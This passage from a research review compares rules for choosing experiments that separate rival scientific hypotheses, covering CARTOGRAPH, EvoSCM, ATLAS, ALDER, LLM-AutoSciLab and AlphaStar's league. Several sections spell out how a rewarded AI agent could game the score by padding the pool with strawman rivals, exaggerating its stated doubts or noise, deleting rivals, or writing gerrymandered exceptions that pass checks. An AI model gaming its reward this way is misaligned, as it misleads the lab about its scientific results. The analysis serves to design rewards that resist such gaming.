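If the agent adds its seven copies of W and gives each of the eleven hypotheses equal probability, W has 7/11 of the total. The next table shows what happens to experiment 3, where C predicts a rate of 50, W predicts 0 and the others predict 100.

| Score of experiment 3 | A, B and C only | Seven copies of W, equal probabilities | After two past runs count against W |
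|---|---|---|---|
| Average separation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement V, or Box–Hill | 117 | 486 | 118 |
| Expected information gain, bits | 0.81 | 1.24 | 0.81 |

When the hypotheses have equal probabilities, disagreement and information gain are as easy to inflate as the average. Earlier data can prevent this by lowering W's probability. The last column includes two earlier runs, on separate equipment, in which product formed. Allowing for faults, each result is 100 times less likely under W than under the others. The first run cuts W's total probability to 1.7%, and W then adds 0.11 bits. The second cuts it to about 0.02%, and W then adds 0.002 bits.

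The probabilities must follow from past data by a rule that the agent cannot change, because an agent rewarded for information has a reason to exaggerate its doubts, especially about rivals that it knows how to refute. If the agent honestly gives the focal hypothesis 97% and each rival 1%, every experiment scores only 0.08 bits. If it pretends that all four are equally likely, it can score ten times as much, and if it gives A half the probability, it can score a full bit from experiment 1.

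Noise estimates can be abused in the same way. Halving the stated noise quadruples V, so the estimate should come from repeated measurements. Murphy's formula also assumes the noise is the same under every model, which is often false when models have uncertain constants.

An agent that can delete rival hypotheses can inflate the score under every rule here. Deleting C raises the equilibrium value to 1/2, just as never proposing it did, and raises the information gain of experiment 1 from 0.81 to 0.92 bits.

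It seems best to use the two strongest rules for different purposes. Equilibrium weights can set the reward, because padding doesn't affect them and they need no probabilities. The lab can use information gain to choose which proposed experiments to run next, because this avoids running experiments whose answers are known.

### Two objections to information gain

*Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) points out that the experiment with the higher expected gain can be less likely to lead to the right conclusion. For example, a researcher might have two equally likely hypotheses and a choice of two assays. The first assay gives a conclusive answer half the time and visibly fails otherwise. The second always gives an answer, which is right 80% of the time. The expected gain is 0.5 bits for the first and 0.28 for the second, but a researcher who must decide after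 one run will be right 75% of the time with the first and 80% with the second.

The objection is weaker for a lab that can repeat its experiments, and it is serious mainly for the last run the budget allows. After two runs, the first assay leads to the right conclusion 87.5% of the time. The second still does so only 80% of the time, because the researcher has to guess when its two results conflict.

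The other objection is more worrying for an agent that favours its own hypothesis. *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint, 2015) shows that choosing the largest expected gain at each step can keep a researcher stuck in a false belief. In its example, two models could explain a curve, and the first two observations happen to give the wrong one a probability of about 90%. Evidence for the right model would first move the belief towards 50–50, which increases entropy. It would reduce entropy overall only if it pushed the right model above 90%. The rule therefore picks a point close to the existing observations, where the result will probably confirm the current belief.

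Expected information gain is the average divergence D(new belief ‖ old belief). Kulick and colleagues swap the two arguments and maximise the average of D(old belief ‖ new belief), which rewards large changes in either direction. In the same example, the modified rule chose a more challenging observation and recovered much faster. However, the new divergence is infinite if any outcome would reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero. All three noiseless enzyme experiments would score infinity, so the rule can't rank them without an allowance for faults.

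### Steering towards open questions

Unweighted disagreement is also flawed because models can disagree strongly about something the lab has already settled. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) addresses this with CARTOGRAPH, a program that chooses experiments for a fixed library of models. The models draw on a shared list of mechanisms, each with a coefficient for its strength, and different models leave out different mechanisms. A coefficient is in dispute if the models differ on it.

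1. For every candidate experiment, CARTOGRAPH calculates how far apart each pair of models would move if a disputed coefficient changed slightly.
2. It collects these figures for the experiments already run and finds the combinations of coefficients that those experiments barely affected. These form the *unresolved subspace*.
3. It scores each candidate by its effect on the unresolved combinations alone, and runs the one with the highest score.
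4. It stops when no unresolved combination remains.

When candidate experiments are random, choosing the one with the most total disagreement can waste most of its strength. Shah and Kartik prove that if k of d independent directions are unresolved, this experiment puts on average only k/d of its strength into them. That is half when one of two directions is unresolved, but only 6% when one of 16 is.

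The simplest version of the score adds up the information an experiment provides about all unresolved combinations. A refined version, CARTOGRAPH-A, calculates the expected fall in their total variance. Suppose two coefficients are unresolved, each with variance 1. One experiment provides 10 units of information about the first coefficient and none about the second, while another provides 3 units about each.

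| | 10 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 10 | 6 |
| Fall in variance (CARTOGRAPH-A) | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| Expected information gain, bits | 1.73 | 2.00 |

The simple score picks the first experiment, though most of those 10 units are redundant. CARTOGRAPH-A and information gain both pick the second.

Shah and Kartik tested the methods on a simulated cascade, a chain of linked differential equations. They used eight candidate experiments and ran 144 trials for each number of coefficients. The table shows how often each method chose the experiment that was best for the next step.

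| Coefficients | Simple score | CARTOGRAPH-A | Information gain | Box–Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 44% | 43% |
| 4 | 0% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| 8 | 2% | 65% | 63% | 18% |
| 16 | 7% | 72% | 70% | 22% |

Plain disagreement scored the same as the simple score in all four rows. The improvement therefore came from the variance calculation and not from ignoring settled questions, which is surprising given the theorem. Picking at random from eight candidates would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the simple score did worse than chance in three rows, and every method did worse than chance with four coefficients. These results come from one simulated system, which may put some rules at a greater disadvantage than other systems would.

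CARTOGRAPH-A's close match with information gain suggests that teams who can calculate the gain don't need the newer method. CARTOGRAPH-A's advantage is that it works with simulators that don't supply a full probability distribution. All the formulas assume Gaussian noise and models that are nearly linear around the current fit. On a small library of three drug-absorption models, the simple score beat plain disagreement in one scenario and tied in the other six, which is roughly what the k/d result predicts for so few coefficients.

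### Experiments in which every model is wrong

Models usually differ most where nobody has tested them, so a rule that rewards disagreement tends to favor extreme conditions. For example, the saturating curve and rival A differ much more at a substrate level of 1000 than at 100. But at 1000, some of the substrate might not dissolve, and neither hypothesis includes solubility.

Suppose the saturating curve predicts 99.9, A predicts 50, and the reading is 70. A is wrong by 10 noise units and the curve by 15. Bayes' rule then favours A by about 10²⁷ to 1, even though the result is strong evidence against both. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) says that methods like Box and Hill's, which continue until one model has nearly all the probability, "implicitly favour the least inaccurate model".

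One reply is to use a score with an upper limit, such as information gain. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, V rises from 5 at the lower dose to 156 at the higher one, but information gain rises only from 0.95 bits to 1.00. Even a small penalty for extreme conditions then makes the lower dose the better choice.

The hypotheses could also include more uncertainty where they are untested. If the allowed error at the higher dose were 20 instead of 2 for both, their separation there would fall to 2.5, below the 4.5 at the lower dose. This requires agents to report uncertainty honestly, and an agent could exaggerate it where its own hypothesis is likely to fail.

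A third reply is that extreme experiments are worth running, because a result that contradicts every model reveals a gap in the pool, but that it is a mistake to credit the model that fits the result best. A *chi-squared test*, which compares a model's errors with the expected noise, can reject all the models at once, and in the example it would reject both. When the best model in Murphy's pool fits badly, the system prompts its language model for new candidates.

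CARTOGRAPH has a similar check, which withdraws its conclusion if even the best model's errors are too large relative to the data. Shah and Kartik tried it on three drug mechanisms missing from the library. Each time, the program first identified a library model, then retracted the claim as data accumulated. It did not retract its identification of a control whose mechanism was in the library. The best model's uncertainty stayed low throughout, so it did not reveal the mistake. The threshold needs care, because the check caught all three failures at 0.20 and 0.25 but missed one at 0.30 and all three at 0.35.

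A sensible rule would be to reward an agent for separating hypotheses only when at least one of them passes such a test. If none passes, the agent could receive a fixed reward of about the usual size, so that it has no reason to avoid experiments that might show the pool has no adequate hypothesis.

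## Systems that test populations of hypotheses

A rule for scoring experiments must be part of a larger system that proposes hypotheses, runs the chosen experiments and revises whatever fails. Roboticists built such a system two decades ago. In 2026, several groups built new versions that use language models or neural networks to generate the hypotheses, and their results give some idea of what a population of hypotheses adds.

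### Models that evolve against tests

The *estimation-exploration algorithm* evolves two populations, one of models of a hidden system and one of tests to run on it. *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) bases each model's fitness on how well it explains all the results so far, and each test's fitness on how much the best models disagree about its outcome.

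1. Run a random test on the hidden system and record the result.
2. Evolve models that fit all the recorded results, and keep the best few. This is the estimation phase.
3. Evolve a new test, starting from random ones, that makes those models disagree as much as possible. This is the exploration phase.
4. Run the new test, add its result to the record, and return to step 2.

The loop ends when a model is accurate enough or the budget runs out. Bongard and Lipson used it on four problems, including inferring a gene network and diagnosing damage to a robot.

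They argue that the algorithm avoids cycling because the hidden system stays the same. In the enzyme game, the generator could return to A as soon as the experimenter stopped running experiment 1. Here a model must fit every past result, so a model of A would still have to fit the old measurement at high substrate. The strawman W fits the past results badly, so it never joins the few best models whose disagreements determine the next test.

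The argument depends on the system giving consistent results. If an injector were blocked, every later model would have to fit the false reading. The algorithm also needs varied models, since ten copies of one model predict the same result for every test and give it no disagreement to use in choosing the next one. Bongard and Lipson therefore recommend keeping the models diverse. Failing that, they suggest looking for tests whose predicted outcomes differ from anything observed before.

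### Tests that are too hard

In *'Managed Challenge' Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification*, Bongard and Lipson (2005) tried the algorithm on the "two-eyed monster", a pair of equations that describe how two quantities change over time. The algorithm was given the form of the equations but not their five constants. Each test set the starting values of the two quantities and recorded how they changed over the next two seconds.

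The estimation phase began with 300 random sets of constants. Each new set competed only with the more similar of its two parents, which protects variety much as local competition does in MAP-Elites. The phase ended when the best model's error fell to 0.1 or had not improved for 20 generations. The ten best models then went to the exploration phase, which evolved 300 random tests for 30 generations and picked the test for which the ten models' predictions had the largest variance. A run had 40 passes, so it needed at most 40 tests on the hidden system.

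Three of the five constants appear in the equations only as two ratios, so doubling all three doesn't change any prediction. Bongard and Lipson scored the models by their predictions for 1,000 new starting points, which gives equivalent models the same score.

In early trials, the algorithm ran into *disengagement*, where one population gets so far ahead of the other that selection stops working. This happens when tests are so easy that every model passes or so hard that every model fails. W causes the easy kind of disengagement in the enzyme game, and the two-eyed monster caused the hard kind.

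Picking the test with the most disagreement can cause this. When ten models make ten very different predictions, the most likely reason may be that none of them is accurate in that region. The true result then lies far from all ten predictions, and the models are about equally bad. Averaging error over all the tests can make the problem worse. Suppose a model has an error of 0.1 on nine tests and 300 on the tenth. Halving its error on the nine would lower the average only from 30.09 to 30.05, so the improvement would barely affect selection.

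Bongard and Lipson's remedy is *managed challenge*, which keeps the tests at a difficulty from which the models can still learn. If the best model's error is still above a threshold ε after a pass, the program moves the latest test and its result to a *test bank*, and the models no longer have to fit it. Before designing another test, the program checks whether it can return a stored result to the data without pushing the best model's error above 2ε. If it can, that result stays in the data permanently and takes the place of a new run on the hidden system. They compared four conditions, with and without evolved tests and with and without the bank, using 60 runs for each. They report that the bank led to more accurate models from fewer tests. It also helped in a harder version of the task, where the algorithm had to find the equations as well as the constants.

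The bank suits a search for models better than a contest between hypotheses. It sets aside results that contradict every current model, and an agent defending its own hypothesis would have an incentive to leave them there permanently. A designer could use the bank to choose which results the search tries to fit next, but still count every banked result against the hypotheses when reporting.

### Language models as the source of hypotheses

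*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar et al., 2026) keeps the loop but replaces evolved models with hypotheses written by language models. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposes equations in batches of five, and the program groups them by structure, ignoring constants. This continues until a new batch barely changes the mix of structures or the total reaches 20. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, uses these groups to suggest ranges of conditions to explore. The program then picks the points within those ranges where the hypotheses' predictions differ most. Once repeated fits to resampled data agree closely enough, the program stops comparing hypotheses and refines the best one.

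The stopping rule for proposals would end the search too early if the generator had collapsed. A collapsed generator writes the same equation every time, so its mix is stable from the start, and the program would stop after two batches with one hypothesis, as if the search were complete.

The main test was NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws in 12 areas such as gravitation and heat conduction, with 20 experiments per law. The next table gives the share of tasks in which each method found the right form of equation or made accurate predictions. The table also includes a set of enzyme problems that Kabra and colleagues built. PySR is a program that searches for equations that fit given data.

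| Method | NewtonBench, right form | NewtonBench, accurate predictions | Enzymes, right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, without experiment design | 24.1% | 74.5% | 7.9% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 24.5% | 68.5% | 5.3% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11.1% | 63.9% | 31.6% |
| Language model alone | 6.5% | 7.4% | 0% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6% | 81.5% | 35.1% |

LLM-AutoSciLab's lead on NewtonBench is large for the form of the equation but only seven points for predictions. Many of the equations scored as wrong must therefore predict nearly the same outcomes as the right one, at least over the range tested. The lead on form is still an advantage, because an equation of the wrong form will probably fail outside that range. But the smaller gap matters more to a designer who distinguishes rival hypotheses by their predictions.

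The basic mechanisms in the enzyme set include the saturating curve and rivals A, B and C. Each experiment sets seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity, and most laws depend on only some of them. The Bayesian design baseline also chooses experiments on which its fitted hypotheses disagree most, but it takes them from a fixed list written by hand, so the comparison is between two sources of rival hypotheses.

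| Enzyme tasks, right form | Fixed list (Bayesian design) | Generated hypotheses (LLM-AutoSciLab) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| Medium | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 0% | 42.9% |
| All | 31.6% | 35.1% |

The fixed list does better than generated hypotheses when the right mechanism is a standard one, and worse when it isn't. This suggests starting a population with the textbook hypotheses and asking a language model for the others.

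The comparison in the bottom row is less reliable than it looks because the two methods appear to have been tested on different sets of tasks. LLM-AutoSciLab's percentages match a total of 57 tasks, 21 of them hard, while those of the baseline, Bayesian design, only fit a total of 38, three of them hard. On the baseline's mix of tasks, LLM-AutoSciLab would score about 31.7%, tying with the baseline. On the full mix, Bayesian design would fall to about 21%, but that estimate relies on its 0% score on just three hard tasks.

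On a third set, of gene networks, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the whole network in 31.1% of tasks, compared with 6.7% for the best baseline. Kabra and colleagues report that performance dropped substantially on all three sets when they removed the disagreement-based choice of experiments.

Two features of the set-up favour the system. The main results come from experiments without noise, and exact recovery of gene networks fell severely when Kabra and colleagues added a moderate amount. The system can also receive scores for how well its intermediate equations match the true law. When available, these scores enter its memory, and an intermediate equation with a clearly better score becomes the final answer. A real laboratory couldn't calculate such scores because it wouldn't know the true law. It's not clear how much the scores improved the results.

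### What a second hypothesis adds

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) imposes more structure on the hypotheses. Each is a *structural causal model*, a graph of causes and effects with an equation for every effect, so it makes a definite prediction for any experiment. In physics tasks, a language model proposes two to four experiments per round and writes down what each hypothesis predicts for each. The program runs the experiment on which the predictions disagree most, giving more weight to hypotheses that fit the data better. The language model then summarises each hypothesis's errors in a short rule, makes the smallest edit that would correct them, and checks the edited hypothesis against all past results.

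They tested the system on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. A language model graded the explanations with a marking scheme written by experts. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

| Hypotheses held | Choice of experiments | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent without EvoSCM | Agent's own | 51.6% | 0.028 |
| 1 | See below | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
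| 4 | Disagreement | 74.9% | 0.00026 |
| Up to 6 | Disagreement | 75.1% | 0.00028 |
| 8 | Disagreement | 75.0% | 0.00027 |
| Up to 6 | Random | 47.5% | 0.105 |

Holding several hypotheses did not help when the experiments were random, and the score fell below the base agent's. With targeted experiments, going from one hypothesis to four raised the explanation score by 12 points and cut the prediction error by a factor of 26. Holding more than four made no visible difference.

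The plateau may mean that four rival hypotheses are enough for these worlds, or that the language model could not generate more distinct ones. A test could separate these explanations by filling the extra places with rivals already known to be distinct.

The row for one hypothesis is puzzling. Disagreement is summed over pairs of hypotheses, so with only one hypothesis the rule scores every experiment zero, and something else must have guided the choice. It may have been the language model's own judgement, since the model still proposes the experiments, or a checklist in the system's instructions for worlds with two particles, which includes reversing the signs of the controls and measuring the force over an eightfold range of distances. A single hypothesis with uncertain constants can also give different predictions for different values of a constant. An experiment chosen to separate those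 predictions would measure the constant but would not distinguish the hypothesis from one with a different mechanism.

With one hypothesis, the method scored 16 points higher than random experiments, and adding more hypotheses raised the score by another 12. Rival hypotheses should therefore get only part of the credit for the 28-point gain. The split is approximate because the random condition also had a larger population, and Zhao and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons.

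A gene-network task from the same paper illustrates the benefit of a second hypothesis. After four experiments, a model in which gene B activates gene C had a smaller error (0.061) than the correct model, in which B represses C (0.104). The system kept both and looked for conditions where they disagreed. Two of the resulting readings of C's activity were:

| Condition | B activates C | B represses C | Observed |
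|---|---|---|---|
| High B | 6.69 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| Low B | 24.56 | 78.25 | 115.25 |

After 16 experiments the system had switched to repression. A system that kept only the best-fitting model would have had to rediscover the right one by revising the one it had kept. In these tasks the language model also received a public list of the kinds of network that could occur, which always included the correct kind.

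EvoSCM recovered the whole network in 77.0% of the gene tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 18.5% for the benchmark's base agent. The base agent's score is lower than the 31.1% that Kabra and colleagues got on the same benchmark with the much older GPT-4o-mini. Details of the set-up have a large effect, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

The population in EvoSCM tends to lose its variety because all its members change to fit the same data. Zhao and colleagues report that experiments became less informative as the hypotheses converged. The general version of the algorithm drops any hypothesis that fails the check against past data and does not replace it. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent does request new candidates when its best model fits badly, but it would not do so for a converged pool that fits well, even though an untried rival might fit equally well.

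In one physics case, EvoSCM had to choose between two inaccurate laws. Their predicted accelerations agreed at long distances but differed by a factor of 2.4 very close to the source, where the system tested them. One law missed the result by 12 noise units and the other by 4. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a decisive choice, but a chi-squared test on the same reading would have rejected both laws. The choice did no harm in this case because the next revision improved the winning law.

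### Whether agents revise what they believe

A test that distinguishes two hypotheses achieves little if the agent keeps the refuted one. Zhao and colleagues cite *AI Scientists Produce Results Without Reasoning Scientifically* (Ríos-García and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that agents rarely make genuine changes to their hypotheses after refutation.

Zhao and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this. They removed parts of EvoSCM one at a time, again on DiscoverPhysics with GPT-5.5.

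| Part removed | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Restricted edits: the model rewrites hypotheses freely | 70.7% |
| Checks against past data | 67.1% |
| Predictions made before the result | 63.5% |
| Causal models: the model writes hypotheses as prose | 48.2% |

Showing the language model the result before it explained anything hurt performance as much as cutting the population to a single hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues think the model can rationalise any result if it has not made a prediction first. This supports the commitment condition in the admission test.

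Prose hypotheses did worse than the base agent. A program can't calculate predictions from prose, so the language model has to judge what each hypothesis implies and whether the data refute it. If agents seldom abandon hypotheses on their own, a program should make that judgement instead, because it can lower a rival's weight by a fixed rule. The same rule should apply to the focal hypothesis, which the agent has even less reason to abandon.

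### Experiments for unknown learners

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model. It addresses a problem from cognitive science in which a subject chooses repeatedly between options, some choices bring a reward, and the researcher wants to infer how the subject learns. An experiment is a schedule that fixes in advance which option would be rewarded on each trial.

In ATLAS, the hypotheses are small neural networks trained to imitate the subject. A penalty on the flow of information inside each network closes connections it doesn't need, and researchers can read the remaining connections as a diagram of a proposed mechanism. ATLAS trains many networks with penalties of different strengths, so some are too simple and others too complex. It then draws an ensemble at random, favouring networks that better predict data they were not trained on. In the runs Éltető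 and colleagues illustrate, the ensemble has only two members.

To design the next experiment, the program starts from a random schedule and flips one reward at a time, keeping each flip that increases disagreement among the networks. It repeats this from 128 starting points and takes the best result. Disagreement here means how much better each network predicts its own simulated choices than the other networks do. Apart from a constant factor, this measure is the Box–Hill score with equal weights, though Éltető and colleagues call it an estimate of information gain.

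The schedules the program finds are unlike those that researchers usually write. When it had to distinguish a learner with a medium learning rate from a very slow one, it rewarded the options in long blocks but left out a single reward in the middle of a block. This omission, which looks like a mistake, appeared in all ten independent runs. One missing reward changes the faster learner's choices noticeably but has almost no effect on the slower learner's.

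Éltető and colleagues tested the full system on two simulated learners. The Q-learner stores a value for each option, while the leaky actor-critic stores its preferences separately from an estimate of how well it is doing overall. The table shows how many experiments the system needed before every run recovered the right diagram.

| Experiments | Q-learner | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100 | 100 |
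| Random rewards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Schedules of a kind that experts use | 1,000 | Never |

This is the clearest evidence that disagreement can reduce the number of experiments needed, because the models were fitted the same way to every kind of data. However, earlier researchers had already used both learners to test this type of network, so the ensemble could represent the right answer.

Éltető and colleagues cite simulations by Musslick and colleagues (2023) in which random experiments beat those chosen by active learning. When every model is wrong in the same way, choosing experiments on which the models disagree produces a narrow set that never reveals the shared error. Random experiments are inefficient, but they can reveal it because they are chosen independently of the models.

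### When random experiments do as well

*ALDER* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) searches for equations that describe how a robot's actions move objects. A language model proposes the form of an equation and a separate program fits the constants. To choose the next experiment, the system scores each option by how much the candidate equations disagree about the result, adds a bonus for unfamiliar conditions, subtracts a penalty for cost and rules out unsafe actions. A verifier then tests the equation on data withheld from the language model. If no equation passes, the system returns none.

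Their test with 60 invented laws separates the benefit of new data from the benefit of choosing it well.

| Version | Laws recovered | Median error in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 43.3% | 0.065 |
| Revisions, but no new experiments | 75.0% | 0.015 |
| Revisions and random experiments | 85.0% | 0.0092 |
| Revisions and chosen experiments (ALDER) | 85.0% | 0.0056 |

New experiments helped, but choosing them at random recovered as many laws as choosing them by disagreement. Choosing by disagreement only lowered the error of the resulting equations. The pattern was the same on two robot tasks. ALDER and the random version each passed the verifier in five of five runs on one task and four of five on the other. ALDER's average errors were lower, but within the spread of the random version's.

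The results for EvoSCM and ATLAS are much less favourable to random experiments. The difference may depend on how rare informative experiments are. A random pick nearly always works if nine in ten experiments would separate the remaining equations, but it will usually fail when two laws differ only very close to the source. Cao and colleagues do report that choosing experiments by disagreement took fewer interactions on average when the list of candidate equations was fixed in advance. A designer can estimate the likely benefit with little effort by calculating what share of the available experiments would separate the members of the current population.

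### Who gains from a weak rival

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations, where experiments take almost no resources and results can be checked against a known answer. Several of the tests were also designed by the people whose systems they favour. Kabra and colleagues built two of their three benchmarks, and Cao and colleagues invented the laws in the table above. Zhao and colleagues used other teams' benchmarks, which is better, but their checklist for physics experiments includes the comparison needed to recognise some of the benchmark's laws.

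For an agent rewarded for separation, there's a more basic limitation.

| System | Source of hypotheses | A hypothesis stays if it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation-exploration | Evolution | Fits all results so far |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | Two language models | Fits, and keeps its form when the data are resampled |
| EvoSCM | Language model | Agrees with past data and is consistent |
| ATLAS | Trained networks | Predicts data left out of training |
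| ALDER | Language model | Fits, and passes a hidden test if it is to be the final answer |

In every system, the hypotheses compete to fit the data. The systems use disagreement between hypotheses to choose experiments, but they don't reward the source of the hypotheses when an experiment separates them. A weak rival would waste a place in the population without benefiting anyone, so none of these systems had to withstand a proposer with a reason to supply one. Their success therefore shows that populations help a system that is trying to find the truth, but not that they would restrain an agent that is rewarded for proposing strawmen.

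In EvoSCM, the same language model writes the hypotheses, proposes the experiments and states the predictions. In the first round of a physics task, the system gives all the hypotheses equal weight, whatever confidence the model reports. This stops the model from favouring a familiar law, but it also gives a strawman as much weight as a serious hypothesis. If training rewarded the model for the disagreement it predicts, it could write one hypothesis it favours and five strawmen.

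The first results would expose those strawmen. After that, the agent would do better with gerrymandered rivals like the exception at concentration 37, which would pass EvoSCM's check against past data. ATLAS's complexity penalty and ALDER's limit on equation size would make such exceptions harder to write. But both teams added these to get simple, readable models, and neither team tested them against a proposer that benefits from evading them.

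## Evidence from game-playing and open-ended learning on size, makeup and cost

EvoSCM showed no visible gain with more than four hypotheses, and most of the other discovery systems used twenty or fewer to choose their experiments. Researchers who train game-playing programs have used hundreds of opponents. Their results are the best available evidence on how large a population should be, what kinds of members it needs, and what resources it requires, although hypotheses differ from opponents in several ways that affect the answers.

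### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time. Its strategies beat one another in loops (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so a program that trains only against itself may cycle through them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar dealt with this. Every agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then trained by reinforcement learning against a *league*, an archive of frozen copies of agents. Three kinds of agent kept adding copies of themselves to it.

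| Agent | Trains against | A copy joins the league | Returns to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself (35%), all past players (50%), players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | The current main agents, or easier past versions if it wins under 20% | When it beats all three main agents over 70% of the time, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
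| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player over 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps | After one copy in four |

In the rival game, the main agent corresponds to the experimenter. A main exploiter corresponds to a generator that searches for a rival that the experimenter's current habits would miss, and a league exploiter to one that searches for a rival that every experiment in the archive would miss. Regular resets are an easy way to guard against collapse. If a generator has narrowed to versions of A, a reset restores its original range, and the archive keeps what it found.

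Vinyals and colleagues tested the makeup of the league in a smaller setting, with one map and one pairing of armies.

| League | Main agent's rating | Score of the whole league against other leagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column compares leagues when each plays its equilibrium mixture, so it roughly measures exploitability. Both kinds of exploiter helped. But the test opponents used for the ratings included agents from a full league, which may favour the bottom row. A league with more kinds of agent probably also used more computing.

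A second test varied only the main agent's opponents.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| The latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play's rating is almost as high as the mixed scheme's, but the last column shows that it lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. Fictitious play retained this ability well but was by far the weakest player, which fits its slow convergence in theory.

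The weighting toward hard opponents is easy to reuse. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the system draws that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ. An alternative weight, x(1 − x), favours opponents near the agent's level. Suppose an experimenter runs experiments 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the admission test has mistakenly admitted a rewording of the focal hypothesis. With p = 2, the draws are as follows.

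| Rival | Chance of separating it | Drawn under (1 − x)² | Drawn under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: enzyme does nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 60% | 7% | 44% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 39% |
| C | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Rewording | 0% | 41% | 0% |

Both rules drop the strawman automatically. The first rule rightly focuses on C, which the experimenter neglects, but it gives even more practice to the rewording, which no experiment can distinguish from the original. It therefore needs a strict test for admitting new hypotheses. The second rule is safe from rewordings but gives C the least practice of the three serious rivals.

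Human data had the largest effect in these tests. An agent trained without it had a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. Starting from imitation of human play raised the rating to 1,020, adding a penalty for drifting away from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding rewards for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. The total gain was about five times the gain from exploiters. This adds to the case for starting a generator of rival hypotheses from textbook hypotheses, and suggests continuing to use them throughout training.

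The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each agent trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, so the twelve together used 16,896 chip-days, or about 46 chip-years. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so three quarters of this computation went to finding weaknesses. The league ended with almost 900 players, but its equilibrium put most of the weight on recent ones. One player held some weight for five days before newer players dominated it completely.

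AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% when trained by imitation alone. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure how much someone could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly.

### Spinning tops

The population size needed depends on the shape of the game. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and higher strategies generally beat lower ones. Width represents the number of strategies of similar skill that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are few ways to lose to everybody or to play superbly, but a great many ways to be mediocre.

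"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves by construction that long cycles of strategies exist. Two players can use their early moves to signal identity numbers to each other, then look up in a prearranged list which of them should win. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of signalling before the result is settled, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody plays like this, but the proof shows how many cycles a game can hold. The evidence that cycling is greatest among strategies of intermediate skill comes from experiments.

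The link to population size is clearest in an idealised layered game, in which every strategy beats everything in the layers below. Suppose the layers hold 1, 3, 9, 5 and 2 strategies, from strongest to weakest. Training repeatedly replaces one member of the population with a strategy that beats all the members. Once the population covers a whole layer, a strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer, so a population of nine, the size of the widest layer, is always large enough. A population that starts in the layer of three needs only three members. Imitation may have helped AlphaStar so much because it let training start above the widest part of the game.

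Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine real games, sampling about 1,000 agents for each. They sorted the agents by *Nash clustering*, which puts every strategy with positive weight in the Nash equilibrium into the top cluster, then repeats the process on the remaining strategies. The clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels. The researchers then started with a population of the k weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest agents in almost all the experiments.

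Some games designed for theoretical study behaved differently. In the Disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the clusters kept growing at higher skill levels because stronger players have to mix over more arrangements.

*JiangJun* (2023), a later study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), found the spinning-top pattern in more than 10,000 games between people. Rock-paper-scissors cycles were most common among players who won 40% to 60% of the time. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because each player in a cycle must beat one player and lose to another, so someone who loses to nearly everyone can't be in many cycles.

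Nobody seems to have measured the shape of a space of hypotheses, but a simple count suggests that it is widest in the middle, like a spinning top. Suppose a lab has ten yes-or-no experiments, and a rival's strength is the number that fail to separate it from the focal hypothesis. In the game's table, one column describes a rival that all ten experiments separate from the focal hypothesis, 252 describe rivals that exactly five separate, and ten describe rivals that only one separates.

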